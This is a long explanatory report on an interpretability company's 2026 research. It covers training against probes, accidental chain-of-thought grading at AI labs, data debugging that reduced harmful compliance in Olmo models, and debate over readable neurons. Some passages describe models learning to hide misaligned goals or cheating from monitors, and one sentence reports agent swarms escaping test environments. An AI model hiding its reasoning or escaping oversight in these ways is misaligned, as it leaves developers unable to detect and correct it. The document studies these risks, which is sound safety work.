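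Together, the experiments count against the premise that training on a probe always destroys the ability to probe. They provide much less evidence about whether probing would fail as a check when it is most needed. Harmful and toxic answers are visible in the text, so researchers could easily compare a probe's results with the model's behavior. The objection mainly concerns a capable model with hidden motives, and none of these models was known to have any.

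Average scores can also miss the cases that matter most. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how this could happen in the case of an OpenAI accident in which a grader saw some chains of thought. If the model mentioned misaligned goals in a tiny fraction of training episodes and the grader marked it down, the model might learn to stop mentioning them but otherwise reason as before. The average score for how easily people can monitor its reasoning would then stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The Zurich and Tübingen study has a similar limitation, because a test on 250 examples of each kind would probably not reveal a failure that affects one case in 10,000.

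### Whether labs would wait for proof

A critic might accept that the research is useful but doubt that labs would wait for its results. One commenter on Nanda's post argued that labs work under an "inverted burden of proof", assuming a training method is harmless until someone shows that it hides bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic at first trained on chains of thought, and OpenAI had to write a paper to make the case against it. The commenter expected that if someone sold a technique that seemed to stop cheating by training on internals, labs would use it without first making sure they had a detector that the training didn't affect.

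Nanda replied that if Goodfire never checked for harm, someone else easily could, and that he would probably give the project to a junior researcher. But he admitted that this might not be enough to stop a lab, and that the researcher would also have to show that the method was failing at its job or breaking a tool people needed. That had been easier with chains of thought, because anyone can read them. He thought model internals had not yet proved important for much besides detecting misuse. His reply partly concedes the commenter's point, since a method could come into use before anyone had shown that the tools it damaged were important.

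Anthropic has also failed to keep a check separate from training when it meant to. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed chains of thought to the training signal in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Another error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Chains of thought had also been exposed when Opus 4 was trained, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. McGrath's plan to train with some tools and test with others would need more discipline than Anthropic showed in these cases, particularly if the two sets of tools were closely related.

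Some of the proposed compromises would limit training on interpretability instead of banning it. Under the proposal in Knight Lee's *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a company could train on interpretability only once, and would have to evaluate the version from before that training and make it as widely available as the new one. Knight Lee compares repeated training to natural selection, with each round removing the bad behaviour that the tools can catch and leaving the rest to develop further.

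A commenter on williawa's post suggested using the tools only to find faults in the training tasks. If a measure of cheating starts to rise, the developer stops training, finds and fixes the tasks that allow cheating, and restarts from a point before it began. The model's reward never depends on the measure, so the model could learn to hide its cheating only by chance. williawa thought even this could undermine the tools, but accepted it as a more cautious option.

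## February to September 2026: tools for large models and training data

Goodfire released Silico, the "model design environment" it had described in February, but opened access gradually. In May 2026, interested teams had to request access, according to the product page, Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, and in June the company was still taking sign-ups for early access. By August, according to the research firm Verdantix, individual researchers could download Silico for macOS, and companies could run a version on their own infrastructure, with some consulting.

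Silico is for teams that train or fine-tune their own models, whereas Ember had offered two of Meta's models on Goodfire's servers. It combines a shared workspace with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments and returns the results. Goodfire calls this agent the "model neuroscientist". Users can break a prediction down into features to see whether it depends on something relevant or on an accident of the dataset. They can also check the model's internal representations for problems such as undertraining, look for the causes of particular failures, and adjust the data or training objective in response.

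Customers have to give the software access to private models and data, and on 22 May Goodfire announced that an independent security audit had found no exceptions. There is less public evidence of how well Silico works for customers. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises a materials model that produced about 30% more viable candidates after receiving feedback from its own internals, but the page doesn't describe the experiment. The company has published much more about collecting activations from very large models and inspecting training data.

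### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

In February, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how Goodfire collected the model's activations. Larger models represent more concepts and finer distinctions, so their autoencoders need more examples. Goodfire estimates that tens of millions of tokens are enough for a small model, but it used 3 billion for Kimi K2 Thinking, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia.

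The residual stream in Kimi K2 has 7,168 dimensions. At two bytes per value, one layer produces

7,168 × 2 bytes = 14.3 kilobytes per token

14.3 kilobytes × 1 billion tokens = 14.3 terabytes

For 3 billion tokens that is 43 terabytes, which Goodfire compressed to about 33. It saved only one of the model's 61 layers. Saving all of them would have taken about 2,600 terabytes before compression.

Speed was a bigger problem, because at 100 tokens per second, the rate Goodfire gives for a naive approach, 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. Companies that serve models to many users get higher speeds with inference servers, programs that keep the processors (GPUs) as busy as possible. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server.

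These servers are fast partly because they rearrange the work, which makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list and cuts long texts into chunks. It also divides the model's weights among eight GPUs, so at many points each GPU has only part of the result.

Goodfire avoided some of this by limiting what the system had to do. It collected activations only while the model processed existing text, which is enough to train an autoencoder. This is much faster than generating text because the model can process many tokens at once instead of one at a time. Goodfire also copied the residual stream just after an MLP layer had added its output, when the eight GPUs had already combined their partial results.

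The data then had to leave the GPUs without delaying the model. Each machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, which produced about 200 megabytes of activations. The GPU made a quick copy in its own memory and carried on with the next batch. A separate process moved the copy to main memory. Another split the batch back into the original texts, recorded each activation's source and position, compressed the data and wrote it to disk.

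Ten machines with a total of 80 GPUs could do the whole job in six hours, whereas Goodfire says a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. Goodfire doesn't give a cost in dollars, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,400, plus storage, which is a small expense for a company with $150 million to spend.

The finished autoencoder let Goodfire steer Kimi's chain of thought in real time by turning features up or down while the model worked on code. Goodfire gave examples and a demonstration in its post. It didn't report how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations or whether steering worked better than simpler methods, so the earlier doubts about sparse autoencoders still apply.

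The engineering is relevant to Nanda's argument that the hard part of selling to frontier labs is getting a technique to run on their systems. Goodfire showed that it could get a technique to run on one of the largest open models using public software. Doing so on a lab's private training system would be a different job, although some of the same solutions might carry over. For example, the frozen copy in the hallucination experiment also only reads text that another model has already written.

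### Predicting what preference data will teach

In its June study of preference tuning, Goodfire tried to suppress formatting and flattery. It also worked on predicting what a dataset will teach a model before training on it, which it calls "predictive data debugging".

For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, DPO computes

Δ = log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

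Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, Δ is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss falls as Δ rises, regardless of why someone preferred the answer. If preferred answers tend to contain more web links, the model may learn to add links.

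To look for such patterns, Bhalla and colleagues ran all of Dolci's pairs through a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet had preference training. They used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active in each answer. To counter feature splitting, they sorted features that tend to occur together into 814 groups. They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred so that the preferences they wanted to measure would not shape the groups.

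For each pair of answers and each group of features, they computed

score = (number active in preferred answer − number active in rejected answer) / number in group

counting a feature as active if it fires on more than 1% of the answer's tokens. Suppose a group of ten features represents refusal, and two of them are active in the preferred answer and eight in the rejected one. The score is −0.6. If the average is also −0.6 among pairs about crime fiction but −0.1 in the rest of the dataset, the difference is −0.5, and the method predicts that training will make the model refuse less often in that context. Comparing with the rest of the dataset matters because preferred answers may be longer, which makes many kinds of feature more likely to appear in them.

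With more than 400,000 combinations of feature group and data group, some will look interesting by chance. The researchers split the dataset in half and kept a combination only if its effect had the same sign in both halves. This filter is weak because a combination with no real effect would pass about half the time. They also ranked combinations by the smaller of the effects in the two halves, which gives better protection.

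They then trained the model and measured how its answers to Dolci prompts had changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). A version for detecting changes tied to particular kinds of prompt was less accurate (R² = 0.58). Many of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data.

The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements behind the high R² of 0.9, so any behaviour it has no feature for will be missing from both. It captured about 83% of the variance in the activations on Dolci. Separate tests of harmful answers, invented links and other habits are a more independent check, and the changes in those tests were in the predicted direction.

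Goodfire argues that simpler ways of examining a dataset would tell developers less. Ordinary text embeddings combine everything about an example into one list of numbers, and a language model reading the examples would have to guess what another model will learn from them. Both arguments are plausible, but Goodfire doesn't report how well either alternative would have predicted the same changes. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), had already used autoencoders to explain preference data in seven datasets. Bhalla and colleagues went further by training a model to test their predictions.

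### Harmful requests in the Olmo models

Dolci comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute that used it to train its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 also publishes intermediate versions of the models, the training recipes and the evaluation suite, so Goodfire could change one part of the training process and measure the result. Ai2 published its own account of the work on 9 September 2026. It focuses on how Olmo became more likely to comply with harmful requests after preference training, particularly when the requests were framed as fiction or hypotheticals.

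The feature groups pointed to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Goodfire has put the results in a public viewer that shows the examples in each group. In one, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks a "rogue AI" to find a dealer who sells a certain substance in discreet packaging, and the preferred answer complies. Before training on such data, a model refused to help a "thriller writer" describe an illegal modification to a Glock handgun. After training, it tried to comply.

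Bhalla and colleagues used a simpler tool than the autoencoder to decide which examples to remove. They subtracted the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get a direction for refusal. They then scored both answers in every pair along this direction, ranked the pairs by how much more the rejected answer resembled a refusal than the preferred one did, and removed the top 5%, about 13,000 pairs.

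They also tried reward shaping, which keeps every pair but changes the loss:

loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s₋ − s₊))

where s₋ and s₊ are the refusal scores of the rejected and preferred answers. The strength of a pair's push on the model is proportional to one minus the value of σ. When training starts, Δ is 0, so an ordinary pair has a push of 0.5. With λ = 2, if the rejected answer scores 1.5 higher for refusal, the push drops to 0.05 and the model learns little from the pair. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 higher, the push rises to 0.95. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen good examples as well as weaken bad ones, while filtering can only remove examples.

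The table gives the results for Olmo 3.1 32B. General ability is the average score on 17 tests, mainly of reasoning and mathematics.

| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary preference training | 14.3% | 100% | 69.8% |
| With steering on preferred answers | 11.6% | 99.6% | 70.1% |
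| With 5% of pairs removed | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
| With reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |

Removing 5% of the pairs more than reversed the rise in harmful responses. This is good evidence that those pairs, as a group, were causing the rise, though it doesn't show how much any single pair contributed. The model kept about 10 of the 11 points it had gained in general ability. These results are fairly trustworthy because the researchers tried only one setting of each method on this model.

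For the smaller Olmo 3 7B, the paper reports the best of several settings. Ordinary preference training had raised the rate of harmful responses only from 12.0% to 13.2%. Filtering lowered it to 5.8% and reward shaping to 1.4%, with no loss of general ability. However, the model with reward shaping answered only 80.4% of harmless requests, compared with 98.0% after ordinary preference training and 89.6% before it. The Llama 8B and 70B models with reward shaping also refused more harmless requests than they had before preference training. This weakens the paper's claim that reward shaping makes models refuse harmful requests without making them refuse harmless ones. For many developers, removing 5% of the data would be the better choice.

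### Finding a habit and fixing it

The method also found habits that nobody had thought to test for. One group of Dolci prompts contains requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred answers are detailed stories, and the rejected ones are polite refusals.

These habits were easier to find than to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tested each of four habits on 100 prompts. For two of the habits, they also tried removing examples from the data that matched a plain text search. Lower numbers are better.

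| Habit | Before preference training | After | After, with text search | After, with best interpretability-based fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Pond stories (content score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Recognising benchmarks | 8% | 25% | – | 23% |
| Praise for nonsense physics (score) | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |

The text search worked best for invented links. It removed all 9,732 pairs whose preferred answer contained a web address, but reversed only about 15% of the increase. Reward shaping reversed about 3%. For the pond stories, a search for words about flatulence removed 0.1% of the data and barely helped. Removing the 0.3% of the data in a group that the autoencoder had identified didn't help.

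The researchers think the model had already learned to write pond stories during supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage whose data contains many more of them, and that other preference examples may have strengthened the habit. Developers can therefore remove examples that clearly teach a habit and still end up with a model that has it.

A text search only works if someone knows what to search for, though, and few people would think to look for dead fish. These experiments fit the DeepMind team's view of autoencoders as tools for exploration. The autoencoders were good at finding problems, but simple directions and text searches usually did at least as well at fixing them.

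Bhalla and colleagues blame many of the failures on a shortage of clear examples. To support this, they used reward shaping to make a model more poetic, applying it only to the 2.4% of pairs that another language model had classified as creative writing. The model gained 40 Elo points on a creative writing benchmark, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons with the ordinary version, and its general ability didn't suffer. But this experiment strengthened a trait, which may be easier than removing one. Invented links don't fit the explanation very well either, since preferred answers with web addresses accounted for 3.75% of the data.

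### Rare examples and larger models

A model's size may also affect which rare habits it learns. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (June 2026), Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, including Goodfire researchers, asked why small models fail at some tasks even with unlimited training data.

They began with simple networks that learn several tasks at once. In theory, a network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility:

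utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters to it

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has features with importance 1, 0.5 and 0.2, while a rare task makes up 10% and has one feature with importance 1. Multiplying each feature's importance by its task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18 for the common task and 0.1 for the rare one. A network with room for three features learns only the common task, however long it trains, while a network with room for four learns both.

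When Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, small networks learned a little of it each time it appeared and forgot it before the next appearance. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only weak updates and overwrote less of what the networks had learned about the rare one. The researchers found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the training data of Olmo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

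If preference training works similarly, a developer who tests a dataset on a small model to save money could miss habits that a larger model would learn from the same few examples. The study looked at pretraining, so this is a guess. Goodfire reported the R² of 0.9 only for a model with 8 billion weights. It hopes to extend the method to other stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

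## October to November 2026: whether single neurons can be read

Most of Goodfire's methods study a model through an intermediate step, such as a sparse autoencoder or a decomposition of the weights. On 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words arguing that much of this may be unnecessary. He writes that people can read a network's neurons directly, and that the field gave up on them because of weak tools and a few misread examples.

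Cammarata now rejects the consensus he helped create. In 2023, he started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, as DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) recounts. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. That same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater had no idea what it did.

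If Cammarata is right, Goodfire could save a lot of work. Every new model needs its own autoencoders, which go out of date as training changes the model. Neurons are part of the model, so there is no second network to retrain, although Goodfire would still have to check that the neurons' old labels fit.

Reading a neuron can mean several things, though, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. A researcher may be able to write a label that fits the inputs a neuron responds to. A better label would also predict how the neuron responds to new inputs and how that response affects the model's output. Even a complete set of good labels might not explain why a model gave a particular answer, because that depends on how its neurons interact.

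### The neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 in Inception v1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers used to study such neurons with feature visualization, which follows the gradient to produce an artificial image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade report, the method tended to add irrelevant details such as whiskers and fur, because the training set had so many photographs of cats and dogs.

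Cammarata kept the artificial images closer to real photographs in how they activate the network. He also looked for what suppressed the neuron most. Fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. He concluded that the neuron detects a sharp V shape opening outwards, found in both a cat's face and the front of a car.

This reinterpretation is convincing because it accounts for images that the old description didn't cover. If the network had combined cats and cars in one neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other, there would be no reason for the neuron to respond to a fireboat.

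Cammarata's second correction concerns a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 and published in *Zoom In*, the paper that introduced many researchers to superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata now writes that nothing reads that combination of neurons. 雷峰网 reports that he traced and cut the connections and found that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including cars seen from the front. The circuit was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and as far as he knows nobody has published another.

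The evidence for superposition goes beyond these two examples. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that stored more features than they had dimensions, and a mistake about Inception v1 doesn't change that result. But Cammarata has weakened the evidence that large networks do the same with their neurons.

### Better-designed image models

Almost no neurons in Inception v1's last layer used to seem interpretable. Cammarata blames the model's architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and tools that made the result look messier than it was. DeepTech describes a comparison with ConvNeXt, a newer design in which layers add their output to a running sum, as they do in a transformer. With the same training data and a similar number of weights, about 99% of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer had a fairly clear function. Cammarata gives a range of 99% to 100%.

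He also trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Larger networks have separate neurons for particular kinds of car, where a small network has one neuron for many kinds.

The last layer may make these results look slightly better than they are, because it feeds directly into categories that people have named. A neuron for a type of car is easy to recognise when the network's task is to name types of object. Language models have no such list of answers to help people label their neurons. Cammarata says, however, that the new image model is readable in every layer, which supports his case better than the last layer alone.

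He cut one early layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch to see what happens when a network runs short of neurons. 雷峰网 reports that all 10 neurons were readable but broader. One neuron for curves and rings had replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks coped with a shortage by packing unrelated things together, these neurons should have been a jumble.

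But superposition doesn't clearly predict a jumble here. The toy networks overlapped only rare features and dropped the less important common ones. Curves and circles occur in nearly every photograph, so a network that behaved like the toy ones might also have kept a few broad shapes and dropped the rest. Squeezing a layer that represents rare things, such as individual dog breeds, would be a fairer test. Cammarata's small networks, with one neuron for many kinds of car, come closer to that.

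雷峰网 also reports that the features a sparse autoencoder extracted were several times broader than the network's own neurons, although the method is meant to find narrower ones.

### Poles and recursive generalization

Neurons in recent language models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons in Inception v1. In a common design called SwiGLU, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, s and v, and multiplies them after passing the first through a smooth function:

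activation = SiLU(s) × v

SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. SiLU(s) is close to s when s is large and close to zero when s is very negative, so s works as a gate. If s is 3 and v is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7w to the stream. If v is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7w.

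A pole is one of the two signs of a neuron's activation. This neuron's positive pole adds w and its negative pole subtracts it. The two poles can respond to different kinds of text. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

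The 90% is a share of poles, so it doesn't measure how many neurons have a single meaning. A neuron that responds to legal contracts at one pole and to recipes at the other has two unrelated meanings, yet each of its poles counts as having only one.

Whether a neuron has one job or several also depends on how many weak activations the researchers include. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These could be counted as parts of one job or as separate jobs. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to have some unrelated jobs until the researchers noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Their tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

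Cammarata acknowledges that the number is rough and wants readers to take it as a general indication. He writes that early reviewers felt "unanchored" when he left it out. DeepTech warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, since the two projects used different models, tools and criteria. The improvement is probably real, but these figures don't show how large it is.

Cammarata thinks most of what still looks polysemantic results from "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts responding to new things, each an extension of something it already responds to. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron was combining unrelated things.

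Single neurons are hard to read because a person can connect almost any two things in a few steps. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow objects, round objects and a dog in a field of flowers, and ends up at broccoli. Goodfire's later research includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters, and Colorado also gets tornadoes, so there are at least two plausible explanations for the second role, and they can't both be the main one.

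If the explanation is right, training records should show the response to "diy" appearing after the response to "iy" and before the response to "do it yourself", with the later responses using the earlier ones. Cammarata writes that he can now watch neurons grow during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. That is much better evidence than a plausible chain of associations, but because he chose where to look, a count of how often randomly chosen neurons follow the pattern would be stronger.

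### Whether a label predicts what a neuron does

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its MLP layers into many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The researchers first measured how many neurons matter at once. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token contain 4,096 neurons. They kept the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that is a rise of 0.058, so the model assigns about 6% less probability to the correct next token, on a geometric average.

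That is a small increase in loss for removing so much. With Goodfire's parameter decomposition, loss rose by about 11% when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts they had marked as important, though they used a different and much smaller model. A small rise in average loss can still hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations, in which both of a neuron's weighted sums are negative. These activations are evidently useful in some cases, even though they are usually weak. With s at −3 and v at −2, for example, the activation is only 0.28.

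The researchers then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations that worked in similar ways into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The paper is more cautious than the essay's title and states that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

Sorting activations this way can reveal that a neuron has the same effect on inputs that look unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), research done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates didn't mention John,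 so someone relying on it would have missed the neuron's effect.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This independently supports part of Cammarata's argument, with evidence from a different model and company. It doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one purpose, because the same contribution can be useful in unrelated situations, as it is with John.

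To test their own labels, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it. A separate model then used the description for several tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Imitate the neuron's activations, token by token, where it is strongly active | Recovered 73% of the damage from removing it |
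| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text |

The first result comes from the least demanding test. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the model using the description is right 95% of the time whether the neuron activates or not. Given 100,000 passages, the model would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also pick out 4,995 that don't. Random text also makes the task easier, because even a vague description such as "American places" would distinguish passages about Colorado from most other writing.

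DeepTech reports a harder test from Cammarata's essay, on 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used the descriptions to write passages that should activate each neuron and passages on similar subjects that shouldn't. For the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the passages meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. The descriptions therefore capture much of what distinguishes a neuron from similar ones, though about a quarter of their positive predictions fail.

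The imitation test is the most informative of the three in the table because it measures the effect on the model. The researchers removed a neuron's contribution, replaced it with activations guessed from the description, and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered. If removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect imitation could undo all of that, a 73% recovery would leave a rise of 0.0027. This is a strong result for a short, plain-language description, but it applies to one neuron at a time and only where that neuron is strongly active. If researchers replaced hundreds of neurons in every layer with guesses, the errors might cancel out or compound, and researchers can't predict which from the result for one neuron.

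The texts may also have made prediction easier. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of a network should predict its behaviour in new situations, since researchers originally took up such work because models do unexpected things. The post suggests trying the labels on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell a researcher more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. Goodfire's descriptions could do well on ordinary text and still fail this test on a jailbreak, where a safety team would need them most.

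### Whether labels add up to an explanation

The essay drew much more attention than most interpretability research. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman praised it and that a prominent researcher there called it a "major moment in scientific history". Part of the appeal was the hope that readable neurons would let developers see why AI agents go wrong and stop them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review drew a similar link, noting that the essay followed a summer in which swarms of agents had escaped their test environments.

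Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

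"Hunch" was a fair word for parts of the essay, which is framed as a working hypothesis. The companion paper makes the word less fair, at least on whether labels predict what neurons do. Potts's other point still holds, because finding a cause of bad behaviour takes more than a list of labels.

Hilton's 0.01% is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two figures refer to different things. Two layers with 10,000 neurons each need 20,000 labels, but there are 100 million possible pairs of neurons between them. A researcher could know every label and still know very little about which pairs matter, when they matter and what they produce together. The 0.01% is best read as a judgement about how much is missing, since there is no agreed way to measure the total.

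*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), which Hilton co-wrote, sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. It aims for methods that reveal more about a network's outputs than running it on random inputs does. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a developer who tries 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An explanation that met the standard would let the developer estimate that risk from how the model works. Neuron labels might eventually help, but Goodfire hasn't shown that they do.

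Even explaining a single token may take many neurons. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a study of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token when its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%, the same as in Goodfire's paper.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token instead of choosing experts:

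| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study's results suggest that a complete account of one prediction gets longer as models grow. No person could read an account with 286,000 entries, but an AI agent might, or it might find that a few dozen entries explain the part of the prediction that anyone cares about. Despite its title, the study doesn't test whether neurons have clear meanings, because a model with 286,000 active neurons could still have a perfect label for each.

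Some of the increase may also come from how the team set the limit. A better model starts with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. If a small model's loss is 3, it can rise by 0.087, but a larger model's loss of 2 can rise by only 0.058. The larger model may have to keep extra neurons to stay within the tighter limit.

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% doesn't count the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs for every token and which Goodfire left untouched. When inneratom-ai included them, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%, which is still sparse, but less so than 7.8%.

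Neurons may also be easier to read in mixture-of-experts models. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in these models were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, with a wider gap when the router chose a smaller share of the experts. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The team hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling. Cammarata's 90% estimate comes from a dense model, and he found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar, so the router can't fully explain his results. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate with its own labelling study.

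There is some evidence that researchers can make sense of neurons in groups. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that small circuits of neurons can reproduce what a model does. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata's team has had AI agents examine up to 100,000 attribution graphs, which trace how neurons influence one another and the output. He hopes that each neuron the agents explain will make its neighbours easier to explain.

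He also accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his view that the good news has limits and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Making single neurons readable wouldn't remove superposition from the rest of the model. Each neuron adds to the residual stream along its own direction. With four neurons per dimension in each of 60 layers, there are 240 times as many of these directions as dimensions, so most must overlap with others. Probes and steering often work on the residual stream, where this overlap remains. Attention layers also need a separate explanation.

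Goodfire seems to be planning to use neurons alongside its other tools. In the Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, now the company's chief technology officer, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable. Balsam expects researchers to use parameter decomposition for attention and, for the residual stream, a method that finds features spread over several dimensions. On this view, Cammarata's work makes one part of the model easier to study.

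Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. That fits his DeepMind team's position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. To a team with that position, a readable neuron is useful only if reading it helps to catch or correct something.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. In one case study, fine-tuning mostly reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, which suggests that neuron labels may survive further training.

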